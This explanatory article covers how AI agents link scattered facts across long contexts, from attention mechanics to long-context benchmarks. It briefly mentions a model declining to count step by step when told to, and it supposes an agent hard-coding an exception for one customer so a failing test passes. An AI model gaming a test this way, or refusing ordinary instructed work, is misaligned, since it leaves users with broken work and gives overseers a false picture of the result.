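# Long-running AI agents and the linking of scattered information in a large context

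## What a long-running agent has to work with

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In an agent, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it stops. Some agents now run for a long time. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, describes ambiguous engineering work that the model can run for days. In that time an agent may read thousands of pages of source code, error messages, emails and its own earlier notes. Most of this is never needed again, but some of it is needed once, hundreds of steps later, and only in combination with something else the agent has read.

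Linking means finding two or more separate pieces of information in the agent's context and drawing a conclusion that requires all of them. What work people can give to agents, and what can go wrong when they do, depends partly on how well models link information and how much success at long tasks requires it.

### Tokens and the context window

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, and a long word may be several. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in the Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Code, tables and other languages split differently, so any conversion into words or pages is rough.

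The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The context is the text in the window at a given step. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, everything in a request counts toward the limit: the instructions, the descriptions of available tools, and all earlier messages and tool results. The model's output also counts, including the reasoning it writes before it acts.

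A model also has what it learned in training, such as the fact that Norwegian banks close on Sundays. But training ended before the task began, so the model can't have learned the contents of a private file that the agent opened ten minutes ago. Information like this can influence the next action only if it is still in the context or the agent fetches it again.

The leading developers have converged on context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for all four models in its current line-up, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the small, cheap Haiku 5.5. Google gives 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Argon, which covers the input, reasoning and answer combined. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. These figures come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry based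 on OpenAI's model page, and match those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for an earlier model in the same line. A million tokens is about 2,500 pages, based on the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens make about 500 pages.

These sizes are maximums, and an agent often has less to work with. The same help article lists a million tokens for Haiku 5.5 in ordinary chat but 500,000 in Claude Cowork, one of the company's agent products. Price can also discourage using the full window. TrustList reports that a request to GPT-6.2 Astra with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output, and that the higher rate applies to the whole request. Anthropic also warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot, so a model may fail to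 use a fact even when it is well inside the window.

### How the context fills

The software around the model is called the harness. It runs the tools and decides what goes into the context. On the first call, it sends the model the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. The model reasons and ends its output with a request, for instance to open a file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the end of the context. Then it sends the whole context again, and the model writes its next request. Each step therefore lengthens the context, unless the harness removes something. The full record of steps and results is called the trajectory.

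Unlike a model that is given a long document along with a question, an agent has to gather much of its context itself. In *LOCA-bench*, a test for agents whose context grows as they work, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) stress that an agent typically starts with only a task description and limited knowledge of its surroundings. It has to decide what to look for, and each thing it finds goes into the context. At step 300, much of the context dates from before the agent knew what it would need at that step.

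Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that the instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 on average. By step 300 the context holds 310,000 tokens, and a note that the agent read at step 12 lies 288,000 tokens back, or about 720 pages. A window of a million tokens would be full at step 990, and a window of 200,000, the size of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's, at step 190. Steps in real trajectories vary widely in size, since one log file can add tens of thousands of tokens and a confirmation that a file was saved adds almost none.

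If the input no longer fits in the context window, the model's interface rejects the request. Harnesses avoid this mainly through compaction, which replaces earlier history with a shorter summary, and through external memory, such as a set of files that the agent can write to and search. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory system for agents, therefore separates accessed information, which is in the window, from accessible information, which the agent can reach only by using a tool. It puts accessed information at roughly 100,000 to 1 million tokens and accessible information at 10 million or more.

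### What makes a task long

A long-horizon task consists of many dependent steps, in which later steps need what earlier ones found or decided. "Long" can refer to at least three quantities here. The length of the task usually means the time a human expert would need for it, and the time horizon, a common yardstick for agents, is a length of this kind. The number of steps counts the agent's actions. The number of tokens counts the text that the agent reads and writes along the way. (The "days" on Anthropic's product page are something else again: the agent's own running time.)

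The number of actions an agent takes can differ widely from the number of calls to its model, and neither number shows how much text the agent reads. Fox and colleagues tested their system on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a single game can take over 10,000 actions. Their agents could submit up to 30 actions at a time, so 10,000 actions might need fewer than 350 calls to the model. They also tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. They allowed at most 500 actions per game, but each view of the board is a grid of 64 by 64 characters. At four characters per token, that is about 1,000 tokens, and perhaps more, because grids of symbols do not split into tokens as neatly as English does. An agent that used all 500 actions and looked at the board after each one would read about half a million tokens in one game.

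The token count can also grow while the assignment stays the same. Zeng and colleagues keep the wording of each task fixed and increase the material the agent has to explore from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Conversely, a bug that takes an experienced programmer a whole day may involve only two short files.

Old information matters when later steps depend on earlier ones, and none of the three quantities measures that dependence. An agent renaming a field in 400 separate files takes many steps and uses many tokens, but it can finish each file and forget it. Tracing one wrong invoice to its cause may take fewer steps, but any of them may need information from the first hour.

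### A billing program with one failing test

For example, an agent might be repairing a billing program for a company with customers in several countries. At step 12 it reads in an old notes file that Norwegian accounts close on the last banking day of the month. It is working on tax rounding at that point and doesn't need the note. Around step 90 it opens the customer table, where customer 4417 has the country code NO. At step 300 it runs the program's tests, and one fails because customer 4417's April invoice on 30 April comes to 1,450 instead of the expected 1,200. The error message doesn't mention Norway or banks.

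To find the cause, the agent first has to notice that the failure affects only one customer, on the last day of a month, and that the difference of 250 equals a single charge dated 30 April. These details suggest that the program added correctly but put the charge in the wrong month. The agent then has to recall from its earlier reading that customer 4417 is Norwegian and that Norwegian accounts have their own closing rule.

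The agent still has to make the inference. In the test's year, 30 April is a Sunday, so the account closed on Friday 28 April, the last banking day. The charge came in after that and belongs on the May invoice, but the program closes every account on the last calendar day. The fault stayed hidden because the two dates are the same in most months. Customer 4417 is also the only Norwegian customer in the tests.

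The agent could go wrong in many plausible ways. It could suspect a time-zone error, or a mistake in counting the days of 30-day months. Suppose that at step 210 it had read a report of a long-repaired fault in "invoices dated 30 April". That report would be a distractor, meaning that it closely resembles the needed information but has nothing to do with the problem. Perhaps the worst outcome would be for the agent to add an exception to the code for customer 4417 alone, because the test would pass while every other Norwegian customer kept receiving wrong invoices.

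### Four demands on a long context

The same trajectory can serve to separate four things that a long context demands of a model.

- Finding a stated fact: on which day do Norwegian accounts close? One sentence in the notes contains the answer.
- Linking facts: on which day did customer 4417's account close in April? The customer table gives the country, the notes give the rule, and neither is enough without the other.
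- Aggregation, or answering from many pieces spread through the text: how many of the company's customers have a charge on the last day of a month? The agent has to go through all the records and count.
- State tracking, or keeping the current value of something that has changed several times: what is the late fee now, if the agent changed it at steps 40, 95 and 210? Only the last change counts.

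A model can fail at each of these in a different way. In aggregation, the relevant pieces usually look alike, and the model may miss a few of them. In state tracking, an outdated value matches the question as well as the current one, so the model has to use the order of events to tell them apart. In linking, a piece may not look relevant until the model has found the other piece.

Success at the first demand is therefore weak evidence about the others. Zeng and colleagues make a similar objection to most earlier long-context tests, in which the model either locates a few key snippets or gathers scattered facts in a single pass. Practical tasks tend to mix the demands. In one of their tasks, an agent has to compile a student's final exams into a spreadsheet. Some dates are in announcements on a university course site and others are in emails. Some courses have no exam, and the student may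 be exempt from others. The agent has to aggregate information across all the courses, and for a given course it may have to link a date from one place with an exemption from another.

The difficulty of linking depends largely on how visible the connection is. Information is loosely related to a question when it bears on the answer without sharing the question's wording or obvious topic. The note about Norwegian accounts is loosely related to the failed test. The error consists of a customer number, a date and two amounts, and the note contains none of them. The country code connects the two, and it is in a table that the agent opened for another reason. Whether information is loosely related depends on the question as well as the text. The note itself is plain, and it would be easy to match to a question about when Norwegian accounts close.

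This is a problem for any method that looks for resemblance. An agent that searches its record for "4417" or "30 April" will find the customer table and the distractor from step 210, but not the note. It could reach the note in stages, by looking up the customer, seeing the code NO and searching for Norway, but even then a literal search for "Norway" misses a sentence that says "Norwegian". The agent has little reason to try the words that would lead straight to the note until it already suspects the answer. A model can also make the connection without searching, through attention, the operation by which it weighs the earlier tokens in its context as it writes the next one, but the note then has to stand out among some 300,000 other tokens.

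A further difficulty is that the agent had no reason at step 12 to mark the note as important, and a person would probably have read past it too. According to Fox and colleagues, saving less makes an agent's memory easier to search but can discard details whose relevance is "evident only in hindsight". A summary of the billing work written at step 150 could easily have left out the Norwegian rule, because no part of the repair had yet involved closing dates.

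## How a model finds and joins distant pieces of its context

The note about Norwegian accounts is still in the billing agent's context at step 300 unless the harness has removed it. The model can access the note through attention, without a tool. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which attention is the main, and usually the only, operation that carries information from one position in a text to another.

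### Attention step by step

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens, and a second step that processes each vector separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token.

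Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, set out the standard formulas. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices that it learned in training, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. The model then compares the query q of the current token with the key k_j of each token in view. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of m, the number of entries:

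z_j = (q · k_j) / √m

The result is a score, which is high when query and key point in similar directions. A function called softmax turns the n scores into weights:

w_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The output is the weighted sum of the values, w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n. The weights add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Training shapes the matrices, so a query and a key can match even if their tokens share no letters. For example, the country code NO and the word "Norwegian" may well produce similar vectors. Each layer also runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so different heads can detect different kinds of match.

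In these models, a token cannot attend to later tokens. The model computed the note's key and value at step 12, when nothing in the context mentioned customer 4417, and later text cannot change them.

### How length dilutes attention

Suppose that one relevant token scores d points above all the others, and that the other n − 1 tokens score the same. The softmax formula then gives the relevant token a weight of

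e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

Suppose the relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's. Softmax then gives it about e^10, or 22,000, times the weight of any other token. That is about 96% of the total weight in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only about 2% in a context of 1,000,000, even though the scores have not changed. To get back to 96%, the gap would have to rise from 10 to about 16.9.

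The advantage a token needs therefore grows with the logarithm of the length. Bansal and colleagues prove this for the worst case, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same growth when the scores of the irrelevant tokens vary at random. This growth is slow, so a model can probably learn a large enough advantage for a fact that plainly matches the question, but a loosely related fact starts with a smaller one.

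The example leaves out a lot. Real scores are unequal, so most of a million tokens may get almost no weight while a few close distractors get a lot. If 50 distractors score the same as the relevant token, that token can get at most 1/51 of the weight, again about 2%, however short the text is. The model also has many heads in many layers, and only some of them need to concentrate on the right place. A later layer may be able to amplify a faint signal, provided the rest of the sum is uninformative.

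In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that they trained to name the one document in its context that answers a question. With 500 documents, the right one supplied 91% of the attention output at a layer where the model was settling on its answer. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, its share was 1%, while the total output shrank by only about a third. The model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

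Part of that fall occurred because the larger collections also contained more near misses for each question. A conventional search model, which compares the question with each document separately, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same material. Dilution is a good explanation for the remaining gap, because Gollapudi and colleagues nearly closed it by countering dilution. They multiplied the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, as Nakanishi (2025) had proposed in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, and restricted the later layers to a shortlist of 256 documents, which together brought accuracy to about 20%. Google's Gemini-3-flash, without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test. This is close to the search model's result, so dilution may explain little of Gemini's decline.

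### Heads that copy and heads that retrieve

Researchers have identified what some individual attention heads do. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "customer 4417" appeared earlier and the text now reads "customer", an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "customer" and raises the chance of "4417". Even this takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer has to mark each token with the one before it, so that the induction head can search for a token that follows "customer".

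In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that fetch facts from long texts. They hid a sentence (the needle) in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if it gave its highest attention weight to that token in the needle while the model was writing it. Across four model families, only about 3 to 6% of heads copied more than a tenth of the needle.

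They then switched off about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of the total, and every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less harm. The models' wrong answers were still fluent. For example, one needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy San Francisco. With some retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park, and with all of them off it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Switching off retrieval heads also damaged answers that relied on written reasoning, but made little difference when the model answered the same kinds of question directly from what it had learned in training. Written reasoning evidently depends on looking back at the input repeatedly.

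These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the test rewards literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that such a score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example from a paraphrase. Finding loosely related information depends on those heads.

An attention head can also find the right passage without the model using it. Gollapudi and colleagues tested their model with 5,000 documents in its context. At least one head in the layer they examined ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model named that document for only 19%. With this many documents, the heads no longer ranked the same document first, and the sum of their outputs came mostly from other documents.

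### Position and the "lost in the middle" effect

Attention as described so far ignores order. Without position information, shuffling the earlier tokens would leave the weighted sum unchanged, and an agent could not tell the current late fee from an outdated one. Many models, including DeepSeek-V4, use rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them as well as their content.

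How well models used a fact once depended heavily on its position in the context. In "Lost in the Middle," Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was at the beginning or end. For GPT-3.5, accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

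Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using 20 documents and five positions. With reasoning switched off, the gap between the best and worst positions in English was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly better at the two ends, and DeepSeek-V4's gap reached 6.2 points in Arabic. The two DeepSeek models they tested with reasoning switched on varied even less by position. The old warning that models ignore the middle of a text therefore no longer applies to strong models on this kind of test. The position effect could still be larger in long trajectories, because 20 documents are much shorter than an agent's 300,000 tokens and the questions needed only one of them.

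Researchers disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Liu's, attributes the effect to training data, in which some tasks reward recalling the start of a text and others reward recalling the end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the effect from the structure of deep transformers, and finds that it is present before training and grows in relative terms over the first 100 training steps. The small gaps in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that full training can remove most of the effect, whatever its cause.

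### Why linking is harder than finding

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) gives results for a research model with ordinary full attention on texts of 16,000 tokens. The model found a single fact 99% of the time, and 92% of the time when the text also contained similar, confusable facts. It was right 17% of the time when it had to follow a chain of variables, where one is set to a value, a second to the first, and so on. An accumulation of small errors can't explain this, because ten independent searches that each succeed 99% of the time would all succeed about 90% of the time. Sharpening attention with a logarithmic correction raised the chain score only to 19%, so dilution of attention can't be the main cause either.

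Joining the pieces is difficult because the second search depends on the result of the first. In the billing example, a query built from the error message can match the row for customer 4417 in the customer table, and the returned value contains the country code NO. A query for "Norwegian" and "closing date" would match the note, but the model can't form that query until it has the country.

A layer computes all its queries from the vectors that enter it, so if one layer fetches the country, the search for the rule has to wait for a later layer with a head that can carry it out. In Gollapudi and colleagues' 28-layer model, the signal for the right document built up from layer 11 to layer 20, and the first digit of the answer emerged at layer 19, which would have left little room for a second search. Larger models may do better because they have more layers and are trained for more than one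 kind of lookup, but the number of layers still limits how many dependent searches a model can make before it produces a token.

The model could have joined the facts at step 90, when it read the code NO. Attention could have pulled the closing rule from the note into that token's vector, and a single search at step 300 would then have retrieved both the code and the rule. But at step 90, nothing in the context indicated that closing dates would matter more than, say, Norwegian tax rates or the language of the invoices.

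The model's remaining option is to write down the intermediate fact. If it writes "customer 4417 is Norwegian" in its reasoning, those words become tokens at the end of the context. The model processes them from the first layer and computes new queries from them, so the second search can use every layer. This works only if the model thinks to look up the customer's country, which nothing in the error message suggests.

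### How much can pass from earlier text to later text

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, turn this bottleneck into a mathematical model, the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It divides a text at some point into an earlier part, the prefix, and a later part, the suffix. Information about the prefix can reach the suffix in two ways:

- as a summary of at most a bits, which depends on the prefix alone, because the model processed the prefix before it saw the rest;
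- as at most b individual tokens from the prefix, chosen in the light of the suffix, with each token judged separately.

The model can do unlimited computation on either side of the division, but it has to reach the right answer wherever the division falls. A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of a and b suffice for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard if they must grow with the input's length.

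Finding a stated fact is easy because the model needs to attend to only one token and doesn't need a summary. Deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros, the simplest form of aggregation, is hard because the summary has to include a running count. That count takes more bits as the list grows, and the model still needs it even when it attends to a large share of the list.

Two number puzzles resemble linking more closely. Suppose the last number in a list is 7, and the model must decide whether adding one earlier number to it can make a multiple of 10. The model only has to look for numbers ending in 3, and it can check each one separately. If it must add two earlier numbers instead, almost any number could be part of the answer, depending on its partner. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the first puzzle is easy and the second is hard. They also prove that it is hard to decide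 whether a path connects two points in a network, which is the general form of following a chain of facts.

Schnabel and colleagues' proofs work by counting. A summary of *a* bits can take only 2^*a* values, so if there are more possible prefixes than that, two of them must share a summary. They construct prefixes in which the attended tokens are also the same, then choose an ending for which the right answers differ. Because the model has the same information in both cases, it must get one of them wrong.

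One conjecture is that real language models can accurately pass on only a small, fixed amount of information, and tests by the same researchers fit this. Versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did well on most of the easy problems, but on the hard ones, none beat random guessing once inputs reached a length of 200. The same contrast appeared with hotel reviews, where models were much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

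### What written reasoning changes

Those tests did not let the models reason before answering. Schnabel and colleagues also prove that with written reasoning, a 2-bit summary and 3 attended tokens are enough for any problem a computer can solve at all. The model writes down each intermediate state, so each step needs only a little of what came before. However, the reasoning may have to be impractically long.

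Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, work out how long. For the majority problem, the harder number puzzle and the network problem, the reasoning has to grow at least in proportion to the input. GPT-5.2 behaved accordingly. Without reasoning its accuracy soon fell to chance, and with reasoning it was nearly perfect on inputs of up to about 100 items, using more tokens roughly in line with their number. With reasoning switched off and a limit of 50 or 100 words for working in the visible answer, it recovered only part of the loss. (It also sometimes refused to count ones step by step when told to, and jumped to a wrong total.)

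Following a single known chain takes much less reasoning. In what Tomlinson and colleagues call pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the next, and the model needs only one token of reasoning per link, however long the list is. The billing repair resembles this, with one link from the customer to the country and another from the country to the closing rule. Two short sentences of reasoning could be enough in a context of 300,000 tokens, whereas counting all the customers with a charge on the last day of a month would take longer as the number of customers grew.

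BAPO assumes that attention picks out the right token whenever the necessary query exists. Bansal and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't. They tested whether Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters could find a one-line bug planted in up to 10,000 lines of code, or a single error in a log of up to 500 bank transactions. Written reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones. They also prove that the attention weight a reasoning token places on the needed information limits how much of that information the token can carry. If every query the model forms gives the evidence a tiny weight, more reasoning of the same kind won't help.

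The two results are compatible. Reasoning helps a model link information when an intermediate fact leads to a better query, as "Norwegian" does in the billing example. In a log where the faulty line looks like all the others, there may be no such fact to write down.

### Sparse and hybrid attention

With full attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length. Reading a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons for each head in each layer. Several current models therefore use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a small selection of earlier ones. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their attention designs, so most public knowledge comes from open models.

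The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one widely used method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small component called the indexer, which uses little compute, scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one. The model then applies ordinary attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the weights that full attention produced, then trained the whole model with the selection in place. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the GLM-5 models use the same method.

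*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a hybrid design in which different layers use different kinds of attention. Some layers merge each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry, then attend only to the best-scoring entries. Others merge much larger groups and attend to all the resulting entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored keys and values.

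Selection also counteracts dilution. In the earlier example, a token with an advantage of 10 had about 2% of the weight among a million others. If it is one of 2,048 selected tokens, its weight rises to about 91%. If the indexer leaves it out, its weight is zero, and no head in that layer can use it to produce the current token. The model makes a new selection for every token it writes, however, so an omitted token may still be selected later. Once the reasoning contains the words "customer 4417 is Norwegian", the indexer is much more likely to select the note.

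Methods that permanently delete tokens can't recover them if they become relevant later. One such method, H2O, keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026) reports a test in which a model with full attention followed two-step chains correctly 87% of the time in a text of only 2,048 tokens, compared with 0.9% when it used H2O. Such a rule would discard the note about Norwegian accounts, which went unused for almost 300 steps.

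Selection does far less damage when the model has learned it in training. DeepSeek found no substantial loss between its first sparse model and the full-attention version before it, and the sparse model scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long documents. Averages like these could still hide the loss of rare, loosely related facts. In *You Only Index Once* (2026), 2,048 selected tokens captured about 80% of full attention's weight, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as with full attention. A note that matters once in 300 steps could lie in the other 20%, and losing it would barely affect that measure.

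*HySparse2* (2026) compares a model that selects 1,024 separate tokens with one that selects the same number in blocks of 64. The model using separate tokens scored higher at finding one of several similar passages in a long text (21.1 against 12.9) and at following connections in a graph (34.9 against 29.4). A plausible reason is that neighbours of the token that matters fill most of each block. The model using blocks scored slightly higher (40.3 against 38.4) on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant passage share almost no wording, so the advantage of selecting separate tokens may not extend to loosely related information.

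An indexer that learns from full attention is also likely to miss what full attention misses. If full attention gives the Norwegian note almost no weight when the model reads the error message, the indexer learns to rank the note low, and the selection then removes the little influence it had.

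## Tests of linking within a fixed text

To measure how often a model misses something like the Norwegian note, researchers give it a fixed text, no tools, and a question whose answer they already know. They control the text's length, what else it contains, and how closely the question's wording matches the passage that answers it.

### Single needles and RULER

In Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test (2023), the best-known test of this kind, a model has to find one sentence hidden in unrelated text. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a study from the company Chroma, points out that the newest models already had near-perfect scores, which encouraged people to assume that they handled other long-text tasks equally well. But the question usually repeats the needle's words, so a literal match is enough. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a test based on novels,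 adds that the needle is easier to spot because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that one short sentence can hold only a limited amount of evidence.

Hsieh and colleagues designed RULER (2024) to test more than retrieval. *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford University leaderboard by Mai and Attia, sorts RULER's 13 tasks into retrieval, tracing, aggregation and question answering. In a tracing item, widely separated lines might set X1 to 48213, X2 to X1 and X3 to X2, and the model has to name every variable that holds 48213. In an aggregation item, the model may have to pick the most frequent words from a long list. A question-answering item mixes the passages that answer a question with many that don't, and the tester makes it longer by adding more passages that don't answer it.

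Some of RULER's questions come from a collection called HotPotQA and need more than one passage to answer. For instance, one passage might name a film's director and another might give the director's birthplace. Answering requires linking the two passages, but the director's name appears in both and connects them.

### Telling identical requests apart

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) requires the model to choose among several equally good matches. The text is a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing, such as poems and essays, and some of the requests are identical. At the end, the model might have to reproduce the second poem about tapirs, preceded by the code aYooSG8CQg. An answer without the code scores zero. Any other answer is scored by its similarity to the right poem, so an average of 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten answers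 were correct.

Models have improved quickly on this test. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* lists a score of 95.2% for GPT-5 at 128,000 tokens on the easier version, which has two identical requests. With eight identical requests and a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, according to Anthropic's figures in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges.

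Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem. That seems right for this kind of task. However, all eight requests match the final instruction almost word for word, and the model only has to tell them apart by their order. This skill resembles keeping track of a late fee that has changed three times, and would help much less in finding the note about Norwegian accounts.

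### Questions that share no wording with the answer

NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025), short for "no literal matching", removes the wording shared by the question and the needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle mentions that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the needle, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. *HeadMem* (2026) uses 58 combinations of needle and question, with each needle placed at five depths in shuffled text from books, which makes 290 items at every length.

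*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small open models. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task from RULER, both models lost only about 10 points over the same lengths and still scored above 75% at 32,000 tokens.

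Models this small may not have learned where the Semper Opera House is. That gap could explain the poor scores at 4,000 tokens, but not why scores fall as the text gets longer, because the length of the text doesn't change what a model has learned. The paper's own method, which adjusts position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens, so the model was capable of finding at least some of the needles it had missed.

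The developers of the strongest models of late 2026 don't include NoLiMa in their latest long-context results. OpenAI's long-context table for GPT-6 Astra contains only MRCR. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports on the model's tests, includes only ProgramBench, a programming test, in its long-context section.

NoLiMa comes closest to directly testing whether a model can link loosely related information, but it differs from the billing problem in two ways. In NoLiMa, the model usually supplies half of the link from its training. According to Hong and colleagues, 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need such outside knowledge. The billing agent instead needs two private facts that are both in its context. NoLiMa's question also specifies what to look for, a person with some connection to Dresden, whereas the billing program's error message contains no such hint.

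*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version that comes closer to testing linking. A second needle states the connecting fact, so both pieces are in the text, and the model must cite its evidence. In one variant, the second needle contradicts general knowledge. For example, it might place the Semper Opera House in Oslo, and a model that relied on its memory would give the wrong answer. The texts run from 10,000 to 1 million characters, or up to roughly 250,000 tokens.

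### Chroma's tests of length alone

Longer tests are often harder in other ways too, so a falling score may not be due to length. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only the amount of text around them. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. For each combination of needle and surrounding text, they used eight lengths and 11 positions. (Chroma sells a search database for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers should select what goes into a context.)

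One experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. For each of two topics, it used one question and eight needles that answered it with varying directness. One question asked for the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate. To measure resemblance, the experiment used embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and took the cosine of the angle between the question's vector and the needle's. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The scores ran from 0.445 to 0.775 for one topic and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the other.

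In short texts, the stronger models did well even with the least similar needles. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the similar ones. Evidently, the models could make the connection, but the added text stopped them from making it reliably. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Hong and colleagues next added distractors to a text whose needle closely matched the question. The needle gave a classmate's best writing advice, which was to write every week. One distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Some distractors misled the models much more often than others. The Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident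 wrong answer.

The content of the surrounding text also affected the results. Among essays on similar subjects, needles about writing were harder to find than needles about search software, but among scientific papers the needle's topic made little difference. Unexpectedly, all 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Hong and colleagues have no explanation for this. If the result holds for newer models, tests with jumbled filler, including NoLiMa, may overstate how well models would do on an agent's coherent record.

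The experiment closest to a test of linking used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. One question asks how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, so the model has to find two dates and subtract. Hong and colleagues gave each model 306 of these questions twice, once with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that there were no dates for the workshop and the planting. Letting models reason first improved scores on both versions but didn't close the gap between them.

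They also asked models to copy a string of up to 10,000 repeated words with one different word in it. Accuracy again fell with length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes began producing unrelated text. The output in this task grows with the input, so the result is more relevant to long answers than to linking.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also supports the main conclusion. Its central finding is that length alone does harm, even when a model retrieves everything it needs. But newer models have replaced all of those that Hong and colleagues tested, and the size of the effect has probably changed. GPT-6 Astra's scores on MRCR, where seven of the eight matching requests act as distractors, show that a strong model can now resist some distractors across nearly a million tokens.

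### Following links through a graph

GraphWalks, another test from OpenAI, requires the model to join many pieces of information. The text is a long list of one-way connections between randomly named points, such as one from 3fa9 to c07e. In one type of question, the model does a breadth-first search from a given point, finding all the points one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. In the other type, called Parents, it lists every point that leads directly to a given one. The score, F1, combines the share of correct points that the model found with the share of its listed points that are correct.

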